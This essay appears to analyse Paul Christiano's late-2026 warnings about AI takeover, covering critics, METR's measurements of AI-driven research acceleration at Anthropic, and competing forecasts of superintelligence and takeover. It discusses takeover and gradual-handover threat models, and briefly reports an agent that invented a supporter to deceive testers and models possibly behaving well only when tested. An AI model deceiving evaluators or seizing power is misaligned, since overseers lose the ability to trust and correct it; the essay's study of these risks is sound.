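Dellinger's question about the lever is better, because Christiano does share control of one. The committee can lawfully obstruct OpenAI's work by refusing to release a model. In his September statement, Christiano didn't say what would make him vote to do that, or whether he would resign and explain why if the others outvoted him on something important. It would be easier to accept that he can do more good inside if he had said in advance what would count as failure.

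He did offer a general standard, "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can verify very little. The public knows about the two delays because of a lawsuit, and doesn't know which models they concerned or what worried the committee. Not For Private Gain called for OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to disclose when the committee had exercised its authority, what staff and money it had, and what it learned about security incidents and when. Until OpenAI publishes this kind of information, nobody outside can tell whether a director is using his power well or only giving lectures. Christiano can't fix that alone, but the lack of disclosure is a fair complaint about the arrangement he joined.

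Neither the Gizmodo nor the Futurism article includes a comment from Christiano or OpenAI. The closest thing to a reply is the September statement, which he wrote two months before either journalist raised the question.

### The researcher who resigned

On 8 September 2026, the day before OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X, which is roughly what the journalists think a worried person should do. He had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and said he was leaving the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

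Resigning cost Coxon money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest after six, so he left with none. He still had equity in OpenAI.

Coxon's case was more careful than the post's most famous lines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should be making such a decision alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

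Coxon was not responding to Christiano, and the two men disagree less than their choices suggest. Both think the companies are on a dangerous course and can't solve the problem entirely by themselves. They differ mainly in their jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to what he feared. If Christiano left, OpenAI would lose some oversight without losing any research capacity.

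Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a closer comparison to Coxon. Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He stayed at the company and, like Christiano, works on the part of the problem that he thinks needs more attention. As a full-time employee, though, he is open to a charge that an outside director is not, that alignment research can also make a company's products more useful and so help it race.

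When Coxon resigned, Axios counted over 115 million views of his post on the first day, and Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million soon afterwards. But resigning didn't protect him from criticism. Fortune's reporter introduced the post as another doomsday message that leaves the public anxious and unsure what to do next. People who warn from inside a company are told they should leave, but those who leave are still criticized for offering no solution.

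### Does he mean it?

Even if Christiano made the wrong decision in September, he could believe everything he said in November. People often misjudge how much influence they will have inside an institution, and overrating his committee would not show that he isn't really worried.

There is some direct evidence that Christiano is sincere. He is a director of OpenAI, and he says that intruders have been inside its systems and that it should stop improving its training methods. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and its bankers would not want investors to hear this. Cynics usually explain AI insiders' warnings as advertising, since a product that might take over the world sounds powerful. That might explain vague talk of great dangers, but it is a bad explanation of statements like his. Christiano has also said that he holds no OpenAI equity, so he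 would not profit directly from a higher share price.

Dellinger suggested a different motive. He noted that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits that need to raise money, and that urgency can be great for fundraising. He was writing about several people, and he conceded that it might be too cynical to consider only that motive.

Dellinger's general point is reasonable, since donors who think a catastrophe is close may well give more to an organisation that works on preventing it, such as Christiano's Alignment Research Center. But Dellinger gave no evidence about the centre's finances. To show that money had influenced Christiano, one would want to know who funds the centre, whether it was short of cash in the autumn of 2026, and whether donations had followed his earlier warnings.

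The timing doesn't fit very well either. Christiano founded the centre after leaving OpenAI in 2021, so if it depends on donors, it has done so for years. A long-standing need for donations doesn't easily explain why he became much more alarmed over a few months in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't need to frighten donors, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion.

### Is he right?

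The risk of an AI takeover, whether it is 4%, 15% or close to nothing, depends on how fast AI is improving and what the resulting systems would do. Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board affects neither, so the evidence would be the same if he resigned.

The charge can still matter to people who take his numbers on trust. He didn't derive them from a precise model, so readers can't check the calculation and have to rely partly on his judgement. If he didn't mean what he said, the 15% would be worthless, though readers could still assess his arguments about automated research and reward. Most headlines encouraged this reliance by introducing him as an OpenAI board member, even though Patel noted that he was speaking as a private citizen. The title made the warning sound better informed but also hypocritical.

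Christiano's roles could bias his estimate in either direction, if they bias it at all. Running a safety nonprofit gives him some reason to see the danger as large, while having just joined OpenAI's board gives him some reason to think the company can still be fixed, which would lower his estimate. Nobody can tell from the outside which bias is stronger, so I would not adjust his figures for either. Someone who thinks 15% is far too high needs to argue that AI will not take over AI research so soon, or that the resulting systems would not seek power, and Dellinger and Wilkins do not attempt either argument.

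## Where does Zvi Mowshowitz agree with Christiano, and where does he differ?

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Christiano that AI able to overthrow governments could arrive within a year, and he thinks the companies building it have no good plan for what happens then. They differ mainly on the remedy. Christiano wants the companies to pause part of their research until they can protect it, while the only tolerable plan Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligence.

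Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. In the notes to *Pick Your Poison*, his eleventh appearance on the AI podcast Cognitive Revolution, the producers say he writes at least five long posts a week and call him the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle. He also helps distribute large amounts of money to causes he believes in, so his opinion of a warning like Christiano's can matter beyond his readership.

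Mowshowitz's commentary of 20 November follows Patel's interview chapter by chapter. The main bullet points mostly paraphrase Christiano and Patel, and Mowshowitz puts his own comments in nested bullets. Readers can therefore easily attribute a sentence from the post to the wrong person. For example, the statement that humans will probably lose control of AI that they build in a hurry is Christiano's claim in Mowshowitz's words.

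Mowshowitz called Christiano's interview an excellent speech. He told his readers that its content was more important than his own commentary this time, and that they should consider reading or listening to all of it. He was more critical in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a post in the same format about a debate between Patel and an AI safety researcher. He called that discussion interesting but often frustrating, especially the part about whom an AI should be aligned to.

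### Could it happen within a year?

Mowshowitz accepts that AI capable of a takeover could arrive soon, but he hasn't given a probability. In *AI #195* (2026), his weekly post of 19 November, he wrote that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, as might AI systems capable of all remote work or of overthrowing governments, though he added, "We also might not."

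That isn't a disagreement with Christiano, whose one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year leaves two chances in three that it takes longer.

Mowshowitz was already alarmed before the podcast. On 5 November he opened *AI #193* (2026) with a change to Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had written that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz called this a highly scary sentence to put in an S-1, and said that it could happen. A week later, in *AI #194* (2026), he ranked METR's report on the acceleration of AI research among the week's three big stories.

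Mowshowitz did not need Christiano to persuade him. But his agreement adds less support than it would if he had relied on different evidence, because Christiano relied on METR too. Anthropic's S-1 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning that something may happen imminently doesn't mean Anthropic expected it to.

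Mowshowitz and Christiano may differ more over whether a significant slowdown will happen than over anything about technology. In summarising the risk for the next year, Mowshowitz's post says in an aside that it seems likely "we will not" slow down significantly. Christiano doesn't say this in the answer quoted beneath it. He says that some slowing will probably be necessary, and his September estimates allowed for the possibility that it would happen.

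If the aside is Mowshowitz's own view, it greatly raises the estimate of overall risk. In the earlier worked example, a 20% chance that developers move as fast as they can gave a three-year risk of 15%, and raising that chance to 80% brings the risk to about 41%. Two people could agree on every technical question and still differ by 26 percentage points because one expects more restraint from companies and governments.

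Christiano also told Patel that there was very little chance of a transition that looked smooth. Mowshowitz goes slightly further, saying that a transition that fast would not be smooth even if it went as well as possible. This is hard to dispute, since even a perfectly obedient superintelligence, if it arrived next year, would leave governments and workers only months to adapt.

### Did even the optimists about speed guess too slow?

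Mowshowitz writes that AI is advancing "much faster than anyone predicted". He describes a long-running debate over whether progress would be fast, would be slow or had already slowed, and concludes that "even those of us expecting fast were wrong".

Christiano's record mostly supports this. In 2022 he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had argued against him that AI progress could be very abrupt, gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores.

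His broader forecasts were also slow. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy. The example stood for AI far beyond human ability. A 15% chance over about seven years averages a little over 2% a year, whereas he now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in a single year. The two questions aren't identical, and the new figure assumes nobody slows down, but those differences can hardly explain a roughly fifteenfold increase.

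Mowshowitz's "anyone" is still an exaggeration. Since at least 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and nothing has happened yet to suggest that forecast was too slow.

Mowshowitz also made this judgement before some of the most striking evidence for it appeared. He had queued the post before going on holiday, and it came out on the day that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *AI #196* (2026), written after he returned, Mowshowitz reported the proof and said that others were continuing to come "fast and furious".

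Forecasters whose dates have been too late several times in a row should move them earlier, and Christiano has. Now that he has, his past mistakes no longer show whether his new dates are more likely to be too late or too early.

### Could Christiano have said this in 2016?

Mowshowitz writes that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is "remarkably close" to one he might have described in 2016, and that the dynamics are "all very classic".

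Christiano published an essay on 19 November 2016 about aligning "prosaic" AI, meaning AI as capable as humans that developers build without discovering anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. He thought such AI was conceivable, but that nobody would know how to align it and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how. Morgan S (2026) marked the essay's tenth anniversary in *Prosaic AI alignment*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day before Mowshowitz's commentary appeared, and described the essay as a foundational text whose original arguments people may have forgotten.

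In the essay, Christiano gave the example of an automated business trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. A powerful enough one could outcompete human firms, but it could also influence governments and manipulate people, and its owners would have no ready way to make it serve their real interests. He made a similar point in November about agents that pursue reward.

He also rejected the reply that "we'll know how to cross that bridge when we come to it". Ten years later, he told Patel that the companies' best hope is for AI systems to work out alignment during the intelligence explosion, which is more or less the same reply.

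Mowshowitz is mostly right, but Christiano has changed his mind about more than the date. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that AI would probably transform the world gradually. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At about 3% growth a year, output takes more than two decades to double, so a four-year doubling would itself be an enormous and visible change. In Toronto, he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. If that happened soon, the economy might never go through the four-year doubling.

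The speed of the change affects the danger differently from its date, though both could be counted as part of "the timing". If superintelligence arrives ten years earlier than expected but after a long, visible build-up, people still have time to see and correct problems, which they may not have if it arrives after a few months of rapid change. On speed, Christiano's present view is closer to the one he used to argue against.

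### Is an argument that survives ten years a good one?

Mowshowitz doesn't say what should follow from the argument's age. Christiano may have seen the problem early and been borne out by events, or his argument may be insensitive to evidence, so that he would have said much the same whatever had happened since.

The best reason to think it is robust is that events could have gone against it. Researchers might have needed a deep new theory of intelligence to build powerful AI, and that theory might have shown them how to control it. Instead, they got very far by training larger neural networks with better versions of familiar methods. Alignment might have turned out to be easy, but RLHF made chatbots much more useful without solving it. Agents trained on reward might have stayed honest under pressure, but the one that the UK AI Security Institute tested invented a supporter to get its way.

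A sceptic can point out that today's models understand requests in ordinary language and usually do roughly what people meant, which is better than many people worried about AI expected in 2016. Christiano's argument can explain this away too easily. Under his argument, bad behaviour confirms the danger, while good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test or isn't capable enough for the problem to appear. Both explanations could be true, but if good behaviour never counts against the argument, ten years of it could not have reduced his concern.

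Christiano has at least changed his estimates. In April 2023, he put the chance that humans would build AI systems that take over at 22%, with no deadline. In September 2026, he put it at 15% within just three years. He has clearly responded to evidence about how fast AI is improving. It's harder to tell whether he has also responded to evidence about how well current alignment methods work, because a shorter timeline alone would raise a three-year estimate. It would help to know what he would have counted as good news about alignment over the past decade, and how much of it he thinks there has been.

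### Abilities that nobody listed in advance

In *AI #197* (2026), his weekly post of 3 December, Mowshowitz warned that AI would gain abilities in ways people had not considered beforehand, and that anyone who lists the only things AI will do is reasoning from a bad premise. The warning bears on Christiano's takeover scenario, though Mowshowitz was writing about encryption. Three US government offices had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and they and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to methods that resist quantum computers.

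If he is right, finding a flaw in Christiano's story does little to show that people are safe. For instance, showing that billions of copies of an AI could not find enough computers to run on would rule out one route to a takeover, but a system better than humans at almost everything would presumably look for others.

The same reasoning also makes the danger harder to assess. If AI can always find a way that nobody has thought of, no specific safeguard can ever count as sufficient, and a reader can't tell a 5% risk from a 50% one. Mowshowitz's point works best against confident claims that AI can't do something, and is little help in estimating how likely a takeover is.

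He added that some of these surprises might have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies that keep their model weights private did not have a large lead. This fits with Christiano's concern about theft, since such a lead lasts only while others can't copy the models.

### What would a good plan look like?

Mowshowitz is harshest about what the AI companies intend to do once they have superintelligence. In late November, critics accused Anthropic of "handoverism", or planning to let AI systems take charge, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length on X. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz didn't accept the accusation as the critics made it, but made a different criticism: "The Plan is No Plan."

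He explained this on 4 December in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), which has a section headed "'Handoff Is Not the Plan' Is Not a Plan". He wrote that most AI companies and their leaders know that people deeply dislike the idea of a handover and that it isn't a good solution, but they don't have a better one. They use agreeable phrases, he said, talk about doing something democratic, and hope that humans and the new, wiser AI systems will figure something out together.

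Mowshowitz and Christiano describe the companies' approach to alignment in similar terms, but Christiano mainly asks how to make a superintelligence do what its developers intend, while Mowshowitz asks who would be in charge afterwards. That question remains even if Christiano's is solved.

Suppose a company built a superintelligence that faithfully did what people asked. Governments and businesses that let it make their decisions would probably do better than those that didn't, so more and more of them would let it. Eventually people might be unable to take the decisions back because they no longer understood the systems they depended on. AI systems would then hold decisive power that humans couldn't recover, which would meet the ordinary definition of an AI takeover even though there had been no fight and every AI had done as it was told. Christiano's scenario is much more sudden, and it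 isn't clear whether his percentages include the gradual kind.

Mowshowitz says that every alternative to a handover he has heard either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. Part of his reasoning is probably a dilemma he discussed on Cognitive Revolution, between one dominant AI and many competing ones. If one developer controls the only superintelligence, it may be able to rule everyone else. If many developers have one, each is under pressure to let its AI act faster and with less supervision than its rivals allow. Not building superintelligence is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as "doomed or cursed".

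But the plan Mowshowitz prefers may also be unstable. Every country and company capable of building superintelligence would have to keep from building it, even as chips became cheaper and training methods improved. Christiano's argument about theft also applies, because more people could break the agreement if the companies' research secrets leaked. Mowshowitz could fairly answer that he only called the plan less bad than the others, and he wrote that it would be really good for someone to come up with a better one.

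Christiano's pause is easier to imagine because it requires less and might be over within a year. But in his opening summary of the proposal, Mowshowitz says the pause would last until both "our security and alignment" are ready. That combines the podcast's argument about theft with the broader case for safeguards that Christiano made in Toronto. A company can hire people to improve its security and set a date for finishing, but no one can give a date for solving alignment. Waiting for alignment could therefore extend the pause for years, which would bring Christiano's proposal close to Mowshowitz's own.

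Mowshowitz has not given up, however. In his Thanksgiving post, *AI #196*, he wrote that he was thankful for everyone rallying to improve the odds, and that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

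## Do other researchers think it could happen this soon?

Some do, and a few put the odds higher than Christiano does. He gives superhuman AI a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Of the forecasters who published figures in November 2026, the AI Futures Project puts the chance at least that high, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it much lower. Most of the forecasts depend on the same few measurements, so the quality of those measurements matters more than how many people agree.

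### Replies to the podcast

Häggström responded the day after the interview appeared. He had written a week earlier that transformative events might well come within months, which was a change of mind for him, and he said the interview "adds further fuel" to it. He gave no probability. Part of his reason was Christiano's standing as one of the world's most respected AI safety researchers. That is a sensible reason, but it means his agreement adds little independent evidence.

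One of the two doubts Patel raised during the interview was the "sim-to-real gap", the drop in performance when a system trained in simulation has to work in the physical world. Christiano answered that a superintelligence from a data centre would learn quickly from real experience. That answer assumes the superintelligence already exists, and doesn't show that training on code and mathematics is enough to produce one.

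Patel also asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if, as METR had just reported, progress had doubled. Both can be true, because revenue depends on what customers buy and how quickly they change the way they work, and some of METR's evidence was about models that no customer could use yet. Still, if AI had become far more useful in ordinary jobs, sales should eventually reflect that.

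### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, four days before Christiano's first lecture. The report came out of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

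The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

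The estimate varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons behind the 80%. METR may well have had better grounds for its conclusion than it could publish, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

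The public data also fit a less dramatic account. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest type of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This matched the data quite well, though it still means that progress sped up by more than half. The account is less dramatic because a company benefits only once from moving to a larger type of model, while the gains from a feedback loop build on each other.

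In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why a doubling could mean much more

The doubling alarmed some researchers because it seems to require so much extra labour. Ajeya Cotra estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic report or see the redacted evidence.

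She argues that progress comes from more computing power and better methods, so doubling overall progress requires roughly tripling progress in methods if computing power contributes the same as before. For example, if each used to contribute one unit a year, the total was two. For the total to reach four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. In a simple economic model where labour and chips matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour if the supply of chips stays fixed, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gives a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about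 twelvefold.

Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if better models keep speeding up the researchers who build them. But her calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3. Under the same assumptions, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, an acceleration of 1.3 implies about 2.6 times the labour, which would be a useful productivity gain. An acceleration of 3 implies 25 times the labour, which would suggest that AI was already doing most of the research.

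### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) moved the group's forecasts back towards that scenario. The group reached this view independently of Christiano and relied on the METR report more than any other source.

Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The start of 2028 is under fourteen months away, so Christiano's one in three within a year is close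 to the bottom of their range.

They started by converting METR's estimate into a speed-up due to AI alone, which they put at 1.7. (If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up is 1.72.) Then they used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
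| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods give fairly similar dates, but they rely heavily on the same recent year of data from Anthropic. If that year was unusual, most of the dates are too early.

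The group had also just been badly surprised. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. They have not settled why the model was wrong. In the same update, they adopted revenue as one way to estimate how capable AI must be to automate coding, so the slowdown Patel asked about should count at least a little against their new dates.

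Their older predictions have a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Yet the AI-driven speed-up they infer from METR's report is five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true because the first concerns how capable AI has become and the second concerns how much it helps researchers. The new forecasts depend more on the second, which is harder to measure.

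In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil doubts that the feedback will be strong enough. He is partly responding to Christiano, whom he named as someone he disagrees with. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) recorded a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and summarised their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

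Erdil described himself as slightly more sceptical than that. He gave 10–20% over the next three years, to almost the end of 2029. At a constant rate, that is about 3–7% a year, a tenth to a fifth of Christiano's one in three. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's estimate is for a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI enormously using a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. For this to happen, each improvement has to make the next one quicker to find. If the first doubling in efficiency takes six months, progress accelerates if the next takes three and slows down if it takes nine. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that progress would keep accelerating long enough to produce such a singularity.

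METR's Anthropic report found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But progress could speed up for a year whether the loop continues for a decade's worth of progress or stalls in 2028, so the report can't settle how far the loop will go. Kokotajlo also says he is somewhat uncertain about the acceleration. He mainly expects companies to fully automate AI research, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks present weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

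### OpenAI's own measurements

On 22 November, OpenAI released data that bear on the same question. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its models predict unseen text after pre-training, measured by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

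This looks like independent support for a speed-up, since it comes from another company and another kind of measurement, but OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the change in slope may reflect ordinary human work that had built up over that time.

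The steep fall should end if it comes from a backlog, which will run out, but continue if it comes from research by ever better AI. A few more models will help to distinguish the two explanations. Catching up is a plausible explanation for OpenAI, but it doesn't explain the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic.

Broader measures of ability do not show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR tentatively explained this by differences in how well models use several output tokens (the pieces of text they produce). A model could get much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at using a long chain of reasoning to solve a problem. If that is right, the sevenfold figure overstates how much faster models are becoming useful.

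### Do checkable tasks tell us about research as a whole?

Researchers disagree about dates because they disagree about which tasks count as evidence. AI is improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can easily score millions of attempts by running a program's tests or checking a proof.

Mathematics is the most striking example. Claude helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Checkable work can be hard, and a decade ago few people would have thought this work routine enough for a machine. But the problem had a precise statement and a definite test of success, and Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who released the proof,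 has said he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), contains evidence for both sides. It found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

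The results were worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is real evidence against full automation within months. But METR tested public models, and companies have better ones internally.

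In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered critics of his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. One critic, Cindy Wu, had argued that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that AI can improve on without cheating. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as prediction of unseen text, and that others could include how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that better learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

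Patel also cited a study he had paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han examined training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Han found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. They didn't need experts in medicine or law, so AI that could do machine-learning research could presumably improve the data too.

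Patel's reply is convincing on pre-training but only partly answers Wu. Han studied public pre-training datasets, but the problem Wu raises is greatest in reinforcement learning, where someone has to decide what good work looks like before a model can practise it. A model can also improve on every available measure and still be bad at something nobody measured. Patel himself says that current AI can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job.

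AI could still speed up research a lot before it acquires good judgement. If AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work instantly and the rest still went at human speed, the researcher would work ten times as fast. Going any faster would require speeding up the remaining tenth. Anthropic staff report a twelvefold gain, which would mean that at most about 8% of their old work still runs at the old pace. Either AI already helps with much of the judgement, or the self-reports are too high, which Lifland and colleagues consider possible.

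Some evidence from ordinary work suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared published extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Whether a gap that large rules out short forecasts depends on how fast the real figure is growing. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would close a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam's more damaging point is that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay could be many years. Four months is a short time over which to judge a trend, but the forecasters he criticises also rely heavily on recent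 data.

### How much does the rest of the world slow things down?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the time people and organisations take to change will slow AI's effects a great deal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026 and not written as a reply to Christiano, they argue that the pace of those effects will depend more on such changes than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. When METR's update appeared ten days later, Kapoor told reporters that he wasn't surprised models fell short on the open-ended ones.

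Their argument is strong as an account of the economy. A hospital that buys an excellent AI system still has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and connect old databases. Delays like these could also help explain slowing revenue growth.

It is less reassuring about Christiano's scenario, which begins inside an AI company that is unusually willing to hand work to AI and can do so without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Research could therefore accelerate while most workplaces looked much as they do now. Human institutions would matter more later, when AI systems would need computers, money and people's cooperation. Kapoor and his co-authors give reasons to expect obstacles at that stage, but an AI that broke into computer systems wouldn't have to wait for their owners to adopt it.

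Erdil's forecasts suggest that physical skill will lag. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam and control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would still be far from running a factory or a power grid without people. Christiano expects a superintelligence to close this gap quickly, so the dispute is again about whether training in a data centre can produce one.

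### Superintelligence and takeover are different forecasts

Most of these researchers were forecasting what AI will be able to do, whereas Christiano gave a 10% chance of a takeover. The difference is easy to miss when people talk about "timelines" because, as Mowshowitz notes, the word can refer to anything from a new ability to human extinction.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
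|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | Development does not slow |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any expert, through an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | More than 50% | None stated |
| Erdil | Software-only intelligence explosion | Three years | 10–20% | None stated |
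| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | Misaligned AI in control | "A couple years" | Probable | Companies do not slow substantially |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life | One year | Maybe 20% | None stated |

Buck Shlegeris's figure, which Futurism wrongly gave to Christiano, is for severe disruption and not specifically for a takeover.

Kokotajlo made a similar distinction when Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He replied that he doesn't expect everyone to be dead by then, but he does think people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially.

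A takeover forecast requires both a forecast of AI's abilities and an estimate of how likely such AI would be to seize power, which is a separate dispute. Someone who accepts Patel's 20% figure for Erdil and thinks the resulting AI would have a one-in-four chance of taking over would put the risk of a takeover from AI built before 2029 at 5%. Someone who accepts the same figure but thinks the chance of takeover would be one in fifty would put the risk at 0.4%. Their risk estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, even though they expect superintelligence equally soon.

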